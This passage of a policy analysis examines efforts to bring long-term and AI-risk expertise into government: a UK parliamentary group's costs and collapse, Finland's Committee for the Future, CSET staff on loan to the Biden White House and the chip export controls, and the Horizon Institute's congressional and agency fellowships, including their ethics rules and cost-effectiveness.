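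Attribution fell partly because other organisations had kept pressing the government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pushed it to adopt recommendations on risk. With the new percentages, the group's share of the £1 million in the earlier illustration falls from £570,000 to £335,000, before allowing for the lower impact rating.

The 95% counterfactual score for Scotland was too generous. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, wrote a resolution with the secretariat's help, and her party adopted it and put its substance in its 2021 manifesto. But other charities preferred the term "sustainable development", so the party changed the title of the proposed bill. Groups with enough influence to rename the bill surely contributed more than 5% of the work. By late 2025 Scotland still had no commissioner, and Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely to get one. The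 95% may be fair for the manifesto promise, but if no commissioner is appointed, that promise is worth much less than the post would have been.

The group spent £101,500 over the two reporting periods and claimed three successes, or about £34,000 each. The 2025 review combines two of them, which raises the cost to about £51,000 per success, and one of the remaining two now counts as low impact. That is still cheap if the group caused these successes, given that Ord's plan put the cost of employing one middle-ranking official for a year at around £80,000 or more.

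All these scores come from people who worked for the group, and an outsider might give very different ones. But Hilton stated the estimates clearly enough for others to challenge, and lowered most of them years later.

### One secretary at a time

Money was short by the end of 2020, and Hilton had failed to raise enough to expand. Hilton took another job in February 2021 and cut back to one day a week for the group. Natasha Brian, the junior employee who then did most of the work, resigned in March 2022. Baylon left her other job and was running the secretariat full time by the end of that year. The work now depended on her alone, although the secretariat formally belonged to a think tank, the Centre for Policy Foresight, according to APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

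The group's focus changed with its staff. Hilton had worked on government decision-making, national risk and pandemics. Baylon had a background in defence and planning for different possible futures, and under her the group turned to Ukraine. She worked with a new cross-party group on foresight in the Ukrainian parliament, and in June 2023 they published scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. This work was long-term and followed members' interests, but it wasn't what some of the donors had intended to support. Hilton later wrote that funders close to effective altruism may for a time have been paying for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he should have warned them more clearly.

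Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, reports that the group planned research and events on large language models if it could raise the money. The group also hoped to get its ideas into the party manifestos for the next general election.

In early 2024 Baylon had a family emergency and went to the United States. She had no steady funding to hire a replacement, and the group could not continue without a secretariat. It lost its registration in March 2024 and was still closed when Britain held a general election that July. About half of the MPs elected were new. The group's large inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate, remained an unpublished draft.

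The group had a hundred parliamentarians on its membership list, but this did not keep it open, since none of them had the job of running it. Giving What We Can, a charity that directs donations to organisations it considers effective, had recommended the group based on the Founders Pledge evaluation. Hilton understood that the charity moved some later donations to another fund because the group no longer existed. Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025, and it registered again and resumed events in November.

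### Would a narrower request have worked better?

In 2020 Hilton doubted that effective altruists had chosen the right areas of policy. He argued that even if the best programmers should work on making AI safe, that did not mean people good at policy would achieve more on AI than on disaster planning or the design of institutions. By 2025, however, he thought that work on specific risks might have had more impact than trying to make government better at thinking ahead. He also thought he had probably been right to leave for other work, given how British AI policy had developed since.

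General reform is slow, and ministers can easily agree with it in principle. A specific request, such as one for an AI unit, is harder to evade because the government either creates the unit or doesn't. A later campaign focused much more narrowly on briefing British lawmakers about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

But Ord's request for a three-person AI unit was very specific, and the Lords committee did not take it up. In 2021 few ministers thought AI was urgent. Two years later, after ChatGPT, the government set up a much larger body to test AI models. Brian and Hilton advise pursuing changes that policymakers are ready to accept, and that readiness probably explains more of this than how narrow the request was. A group that is still around when policymakers become ready also has an advantage, which this one had lost by 2024.

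### Finland's permanent committee

Finland has something close to the formal committee that the Cambridge students wanted in the long run. Its parliament set up the Committee for the Future as a temporary body in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Seventeen MPs sit on it, and parliament pays its staff. Once in each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. A family emergency would not close the committee, and the parties have to fill its seats after an election. The new members then have the government's next report to work on.

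The committee's power is limited, however, because it seldom handles legislation. *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon* (2020), by the political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, found that it had a secure place in parliament and gave members of different parties room to discuss distant problems, but had little direct influence on policy. These findings are probably connected. Because the committee cannot block a bill, parties have little reason to fight over it, which makes calm discussion easier, but they can also ignore it more easily.

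The committee took an interest in AI fairly early. It published *Societal Transformation 2018–2037*, in which Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi assessed 100 emerging technologies, including several forms of AI. In 2021 its members put questions to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as an experiment. This let them see what such a system could do, but not whether a more capable one would be dangerous.

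The Lords committee had also asked for a permanent joint committee of both Houses with access to the confidential risk assessment. It would have had a narrower subject than Finland's committee and known more about what the government was planning for. Ministers said they would welcome its scrutiny, which left Parliament to decide whether to create it.

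## University experts on loan to the Biden White House

In the United States, an outside expert can write government policy for a few years without giving up a university job. In 2021, several researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, joined President Biden's White House, where they helped design restrictions on selling advanced computer chips to China.

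Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* says the foundation expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought good advice could decide whether the action helped. The foundation also worried that the risks were still too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice, and that attention from CSET might lead to premature regulation. CSET's goals included preparing its staff and students for important policy jobs, so placing people in government was part of the plan from the start.

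Matheny joined the White House in March 2021. He held three posts at once across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *Former IARPA head lands three new White House tech roles*. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, became the council's senior director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown and ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, also joined the council's staff. By December 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event.

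### How a loan works

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 allows universities, state governments and some nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management's guide for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, explains the procedure. The employee must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. The agency must decide that the loan will benefit both organisations, and then the agency, the lender and the employee sign a written agreement. A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. Either organisation can end it early, and it must end at once if the employee leaves the lender.

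The agency can give the newcomer a temporary federal appointment or take them "on detail", meaning they remain the university's employee while doing government work. Robert Cusick (2006), then head of the government's ethics office, wrote in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that incoming loans were virtually always details. On a detail, the university keeps paying the salary, and the government repays all, some or none of it. The personnel office advises that the organisation that benefits more should pay more of the cost.

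The law, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code (*Government Organization and Employees*), lets the agency and the lending institution agree on who supervises the work. Someone on loan may lead a project and assign tasks to federal staff, but may not discipline them or rate their performance.

Most of the ethics rules for federal employees apply, including several criminal laws:

- People on loan may not work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of the university that lent them, unless the agency grants a waiver. An exemption lets academics on leave work on general policies that affect their university only in the way they affect similar institutions.
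- They may not take outside pay for their government work. Pay from the lender is allowed, because the IPA itself provides for it.
- They may not represent anyone else, including the lender, before a federal agency.
- After they leave, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a grant or contract, in which they took a substantial part.

Cusick's guidance treats the university's financial interests as the borrowed official's own, but does not mention the interests of the university's donors. Someone in an established senior position has to file a public financial disclosure report, while someone with ad hoc duties usually files a confidential one or none.

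Loans are common. The National Science Foundation alone asked Congress to help fund 1,630 of them in its 2025 budget request. But agencies have not had to send loan agreements to the personnel office since 1997, and in 2022 Congress's auditors reported that the office did not know how often agencies used the programme, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### What the 2026 documents add

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) made the terms of Buchanan's loan public, using papers the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had hired Buchanan under the IPA. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The article does not say that Matheny was also on loan.

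The Washington Examiner connected this loan to Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET and to Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021 by the newspaper's count. (The foundation lists grants of $55 million, $8 million and $38.9 million, about $102 million in total.) Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government.

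### The chip controls of October 2022

Trump's first administration had already begun to restrict China's access to chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials to describe how the policy grew. In 2019 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling American technology to Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, without a licence. Suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries did not count as American exports. In 2020 the department responded with the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with the help of American technology. The department could now stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei.

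Around the same time, Buchanan, Chhabra and Saif Khan, another CSET researcher, co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and the machines that make them. By 2021 all three were in the administration. Their first instructions, given during the presidential transition, were to work on controls for chipmaking equipment. With support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they and their colleagues extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from supplying China instead. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and he told the team to keep them narrow.

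The Commerce Department announced the controls on 7 October 2022, about four months after Matheny had left. As CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains, the controls stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. They also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the department banned those too a year later.

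There is good evidence that the CSET group influenced this policy, because its members proposed chip controls, moved into government and then helped design the controls. Each person's contribution is less clear. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who secured the cooperation of four departments. One said Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Semafor, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's attempt to restrict chip exports. Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security until mid-2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), so he held that post when Biden approved the plan.

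The United States would probably have tightened its export controls without any of them. Trump had shown that the legal tools worked, a commission created by Congress recommended controls in 2021, and members of both parties wanted to go further. The group more likely affected how soon the new controls came and how broad they were. Trump's measures had mostly targeted particular companies, while the 2022 controls cut off all of China from the best AI chips.

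It is also debatable whether the controls reduced long-term AI risk. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it warned that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Three weeks before the controls came out, Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as chips. A large lead might give American companies time to be careful. But China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the two countries have competed more fiercely since.

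### The worldwide rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration announced new export controls, which GZERO Media's *Biden has one week left* described as the latest in a series of increasingly tough restrictions. The "AI diffusion" rule covered sales of AI chips around the world, while the 2022 controls applied to China. Officials feared that Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass".

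Buchanan defended the administration's chip policy after leaving office. He told a symposium in April that if computing power was so fundamental to AI, America and its allies "should be careful where we send this" (Combs, 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*).

The Trump administration rescinded the worldwide rule in May 2025. It kept the controls on China, and its AI plan that July did not call for removing them. In August, however, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell China certain weaker chips in return for 15% of the revenue. The Washington Examiner's article does not separate the two policies, so a reader might think Trump had cancelled the 2022 controls. Those controls remained in place after the administration closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design them, also in 2025.

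### RAND and Biden's order on AI

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. That October, Biden signed an executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for that section. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND researcher had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden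 signed it. That overlap makes RAND's influence likely, though other advisers may have suggested some of the same measures.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He cited an announcement the company made a year earlier, which could not show that Matheny was still a member.

### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz had begun asking about outside experts in July 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which Democrats then controlled. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, federal agencies had completed every action due under Biden's order by April but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs, so Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

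He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. In his letter to the foundation, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for the name, duties and written agreement of everyone on loan there. He alleged that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and two departments. The allegation concerned fellows paid by nonprofits, an arrangement different from Buchanan's.

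Cruz gave the agencies two weeks to reply. As a minority member he could not compel them to, and it is unclear how fully they answered. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, with far more power to demand documents. But Biden's appointees were leaving by then, and Trump revoked the AI order the same month. The Washington Examiner obtained the details of Buchanan's loan through its own request, and Cruz's office did not reply when the newspaper asked for comment.

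In November 2024 Cruz turned to a different law, asking Merrick Garland, the attorney general, to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act by trying to influence American AI policy. The act generally requires anyone doing political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to register with the Justice Department. Cruz's main example, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Its staff had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on proposed policies and spoken at a Senate forum, and the Centre was about to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz called its American branch a shell with a "virtual office".

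The Centre had done much of this openly, and foreigners may give American officials their opinions. Cruz would have had to show that someone in the United States was acting under a foreign principal's direction or with its money. The American branch might fit that description, with its British parent as the principal. It is unclear whether the Justice Department ever investigated. Garland left office two months later, and in February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. That made a prosecution over conferences and policy comments very unlikely.

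### Pay, investment and shared belief

Critics of these arrangements complain, among other things, that a private donor was paying public officials. That complaint doesn't fit Buchanan's case well, since the government covered the salary that Georgetown paid him. He told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" and that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts in this way.

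Someone on loan still has a job to return to, and could worry about displeasing the people who fund it. But Buchanan was a Georgetown professor, and his project at CSET had begun with $2 million from another donor, the Hewlett Foundation (CSET, 2019). The complaint about pay is much stronger when the government reimburses nothing. Winters (2022) reports in *Playing Both Sides* that a philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, indirectly paid the salary of a man who became chief of staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies.

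Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic raises a more serious question, because Anthropic did support export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Early in 2025 it urged the Trump administration to keep them. But for the investment to explain the controls, Moskovitz's financial interest would have had to influence Open Philanthropy, then CSET, and then people who had left CSET for government. This is unlikely, because Open Philanthropy funded CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and the CSET researchers were arguing for chip controls before they joined the administration. Even the Washington Examiner acknowledges that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

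Buchanan also said that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". That may well be true, but the rules were not written with a donor's investments in mind. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He gave up the personal profit, but the charity has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the renamed foundation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and as likely to be one of the two main channels for donations after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Officials with ties to its future grantees may find it harder than Buchanan did to answer questions about conflicts of interest.

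The complaint about shared beliefs fits the evidence best. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because it believed he largely shared its aim of doing the most good for the money, and Matheny then hired Buchanan from the think tank that Matheny had founded. As the Washington Examiner observes, donors often support people who already agree with them, and some critics think this gives a rich person's preferences extra weight in policy even if the donor never asks for anything. No ethics rule prevents this, and one would be hard to write because presidents routinely choose advisers for their beliefs. Buchanan said he aimed to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI and that the technology is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which few people in Congress would object to.

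A president whose advisers share beliefs can still overestimate how much independent support a policy has, like the British minister who hears the same opinion from three officials. Gregory Allen, a think-tank researcher, told The Wire China that CSET and the congressional commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on chip policy. Matheny led CSET and sat on the commission, so a recommendation from both was weaker evidence of independent support than it seemed.

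People with other views took part in the decisions. In 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as powerful as the one it had designed to comply with the first controls, and three other departments and the White House overruled her. Biden's staff could also have found out who funded the CSET group, since Open Philanthropy had published its grants and its reasons for them.

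## Paid fellowships in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks

Buchanan reached the White House because the person hiring had already worked with him. An engineer or biologist who knows nobody in Washington has a much harder time. Remco Zwetsloot saw this in 2019 while recruiting staff for CSET. Many applicants understood the technology but had never worked in policy, so it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled knowing of very few programmes where he could send the technical applicants. He later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains and pays such people and helps them find a temporary post in an agency, Congress or a think tank.

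Congress has few AI specialists of its own. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…*, Irwin (2026) reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such employee. He told Irwin that every other office gives AI to someone for whom it is "one of multiple things".

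### From application to a desk in Washington

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* gives the timetable for fellows who will start work in 2027. Applicants had until 30 August 2026 to answer written questions. Horizon then interviews candidates, checks their references and gives them a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. Candidates need to know a technology well, through work, a degree or private study, but don't need policy experience.

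Training runs from January to March and is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing policy memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. The group that trained in early 2026 also studied debates about AI and biosecurity policy, according to Opportunity Desk, a listings site.

In April and May the fellows look for a host. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon starts paying them when they begin work, usually in the summer. A second term is possible, and some fellows can spend one year in a think tank and the next in Congress.

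| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Every fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and, if needed, up to $3,000 to move to Washington. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior level will show whether Horizon can avoid this at $190,000, which is close to the maximum on the government's general pay scale.

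Someone who applied in August 2026 will start work almost a year later, which is a long wait if the shortest AI timelines are right. Horizon's faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, aims to place people who already have government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

### The rules on outside pay

Press reports usually cite the IPA, the law behind Buchanan's loan, as the legal basis for these placements. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) both describe the law as allowing nonprofits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill.

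The wording of the law does not support this. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines the federal agencies that may borrow staff. It covers executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it does not name members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies", but there is no sign that it has added a senator's office, which has little in common with the Library of Congress.

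Horizon can lend fellows to executive agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) if it qualifies to do so. A new recruit would first have to spend 90 days in a career position at Horizon. Congress admits fellows under its own ethics rules.

According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members may not supplement their office budgets with private money or free labour. The House adopted this rule in 1977, after a commission concluded that private interests should not "pay for the conduct of the House's official business". The rule exempts fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and do not give special interests an undue advantage. An organisation outside Congress must run the programme, and members may not raise money for it. The office should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly.

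The Senate requires more paperwork. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires anyone with outside pay who works full time for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the code of conduct. The supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much when the fellowship starts, every quarter, and when it ends. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational.

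That educational condition is awkward for Horizon, whose call for applicants says that government needs people who understand AI and that Horizon fellows "supply that understanding". This benefits the office, but the rules require the fellow to be the main beneficiary. Fellows no doubt learn a great deal, and Congress has accepted scientists on similar terms since the 1970s. But when a fellow is the only person in an office working full time on AI, the office is unlikely to treat them as a student.

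### Money and numbers

Open Philanthropy paid $2.9 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. It also housed the project, because Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not yet have one. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he ran the programme independently of the foundation and had always planned to separate from it. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

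Horizon continued to rely on the same donors after it became independent. The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures, another foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on donations for many rich people in technology. Horizon accepts no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising site. Its written policy is to refuse donors who appear to want the fellowship to produce a specific policy outcome.

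Published figures for the size of the Horizon fellowship differ in date and in what they count. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, reported that more than 50 fellows had been placed. The 2025 group had 27 members and was the largest until then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Early in 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* reported more than 80 fellows in full-time placements since 2022. By July, Horizon was promising new recruits a community of over 100 other fellows and alumni, which probably included the group starting that summer.

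Horizon's claim of "over 150" career moves covers all its programmes. Fellows presumably made many of those moves, so adding this figure to the number of fellows would count them twice. The figure also includes people whom Horizon helped at lower cost, and a career move can mean much less than a year-long paid placement in the Senate.

### Grants of up to $100,000

Some of the others came through the Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme for people who want to work on AI policy. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* describes the 2026–27 version, which lasts nine months. Each participant gets a mentor, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and news of unadvertised jobs. Optional training takes up to about five hours a week for the first four to six weeks. After that, most people spend less than two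 hours a week.

Horizon's program is close to what Impactful Government Careers offered British officials, but with far more money. Participants can ask for up to $100,000 to cover an unpaid or badly paid policy job, a course, a conference or a move to Washington. Horizon decides by estimating how much the money would help their policy career. Applicants don't need a job offer, a degree or any minimum amount of experience.

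A grant can make an unpaid internship possible for someone whose parents cannot pay the rent. A grant is also harder for outsiders to notice than a fellowship, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows and their placements. It seems that a Senate office would still have to report a grant that paid someone to work there for more than four weeks, while a House office would not.

### Politico's investigation

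In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI. The three senators working most closely with him on it, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows handling AI or a related subject, according to Lazzaro in Fortune. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers. Others were at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

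Critics cited by Politico feared that the network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". They also pointed to its ties with leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic. Such companies might benefit if rules against distant catastrophes delayed rules on discrimination or privacy, or if licensing kept smaller competitors out.

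The list of placements is good evidence of access, since these offices were closely involved in writing AI law. But Lazzaro's account gives no example of a fellow changing a bill or causing an office to drop a rule on present harms. Long-term risks and present harms also don't always compete for attention, since a law requiring companies to test a model before release could address both.

Open Philanthropy published its grants, so Lazzaro overstated the case in calling the influence covert. The sums were also small by Washington standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. But fellows have closer access than lobbyists, because they work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings, and they may write the memos for those meetings.

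Two years later the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows who had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had supported export controls and another who had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

The newspaper's most suggestive case concerned Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office had also written letters about Nvidia's dealings with China jointly with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate put the measure in its annual defence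 bill, but Congress left it out of the final version, so it did not become law.

### Horizon's answer

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation directs all of each fellow's work. It says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and that its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's most apocalyptic arguments about AI.

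The fellows' subjects vary. Zwetsloot's examples from the first classes included checking AI tools for unfairness, digital infrastructure in Africa and Russian biotechnology. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Even if Open Philanthropy wanted the fellows to lobby on distant AI risks, their work was not closely focused on those risks.

It is less clear how much control the host has in practice. A chief of staff can assign a fellow to a bill, but if nobody else in the office understands AI, the fellow will probably decide which experts to call and which options to mention first. British civil servants have similar discretion when a minister is busy.

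An organisation can also accept every qualified applicant without regard to ideology and still end up with people who think alike. An effective altruism opportunities board lists the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "global catastrophic risks". People who find the fellowship there are more likely than most technologists to worry about AI disasters. Horizon also advertises through university careers offices, which should bring in a wider range of views. It could show how much its fellows' views vary by surveying each new group about AI and publishing the answers.

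### Disclosure

Tim Stretton, who leads work on Congress at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, made a more general complaint in 2023. He said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon takes no corporate money, so the word "industry" fits it badly. Responding to similar criticism, Zwetsloot said that some people who have worked at large AI companies become quite critical of them. That is true, but an office cannot tell from a fellow's CV whether the fellow is one of them.

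POGO was examining congressional fellowships long before Horizon existed. Its *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* reviewed 630 Senate forms, most of them from 2016 to 2018. About 14% of the reports on fellows' pay omitted the source of the pay. The review also compared the forms with a list of 230 Senate placements arranged by the American Association for the Advancement of Science between 2008 and 2018. Only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms.

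The rules are meant to prevent arrangements like one in which the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 for a year with the Senate energy committee. He worked on an energy bill that included help for advanced reactors, which the society supported and had lobbied for. POGO thought the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules, though it did not accuse the society of planting him.

Horizon is harder to judge under those rules because it has no declared position on any bill, though its largest donors do have opinions about AI policy. Fellows name Horizon on the Senate form because it pays them, and nothing requires a fellowship programme to disclose its own donors. The ethics rules for university staff on loan had the same gap.

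Financial disclosure is another weak point. The Senate requires fellows to disclose their finances only if they earn more than a set salary, which was $132,552 in 2021. Most Horizon fellows earned well below that in 2023, so a fellow who had left an AI company would not have had to disclose any shares in it. Senior fellows, who are paid $190,000, will have to file disclosures.

POGO found that the House keeps no records of its fellows. It wants the House to copy the Senate's disclosure rules, and wants both chambers to put the forms online and bar former fellows from lobbying their old office for a year. POGO does not want to abolish the fellowships, and has paid for congressional fellows itself. It publishes their stipends and limits its contact with them to matters such as pay and personnel.

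Tighter rules would also apply to groups with a much more obvious agenda than Horizon's. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's first congressional fellows (*BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows*) began work in congressional offices in January 2026, while Congress was considering laws on digital assets. Senator Cruz's complaint about Moskovitz's "fellows" would have been more persuasive if he had demanded that every sponsor disclose its donors.

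### How many would have gone into policy anyway?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. A year earlier it gave the figure as 100%, but that included people who went to graduate school, so the fall may reflect a change in what Horizon counts.

Neither figure is strong evidence of the programme's effect, because the fellows were not a random sample of engineers. They had applied for a year in policy, accepted less than a technology company would pay and passed several rounds of selection by an organisation looking for future public servants. Many would have entered policy another way. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, and all of them said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak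 well of a programme that has just launched their career. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

The answer makes a large difference to the price. At the 2027 rates, a year of an ordinary fellow's salary and stipends costs about $150,000, before relocation and Horizon's own staff. A hundred such fellows would cost $15 million. Suppose that 90 of them end up in policy:

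extra people in policy = 90 − number who would have entered anyway

| Would have entered anyway, out of 100 | Extra people in policy | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | $214,000 |
| 50 | 40 | $375,000 |
| 80 | 10 | $1.5 million |

This doesn't count work done during the fellowship, or the benefit of bringing someone into government three years sooner than they would have managed alone. With AI moving so fast, those three years could be the most valuable part. It also treats every policy job as equally useful, though a fellow may leave an AI fellowship for a job in a quite different field.

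Fellows do not usually take a job that somebody else would have had, unlike people coached for existing vacancies. A congressional office gets a fellow's help without paying for it, and judging by what Moran told Irwin, most offices would otherwise have nobody working on AI full time. However, free fellows may make Congress slower to pay for experts of its own. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution by themselves and that government needs this expertise permanently.

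Better staffing does not necessarily lead to better policy. A fellow might persuade a senator to require testing of dangerous models, improve a bill that never passes, or spend the year answering letters about data centres. The number of alumni in government jobs would be the same in all three cases.

### TechCongress and a fairer test

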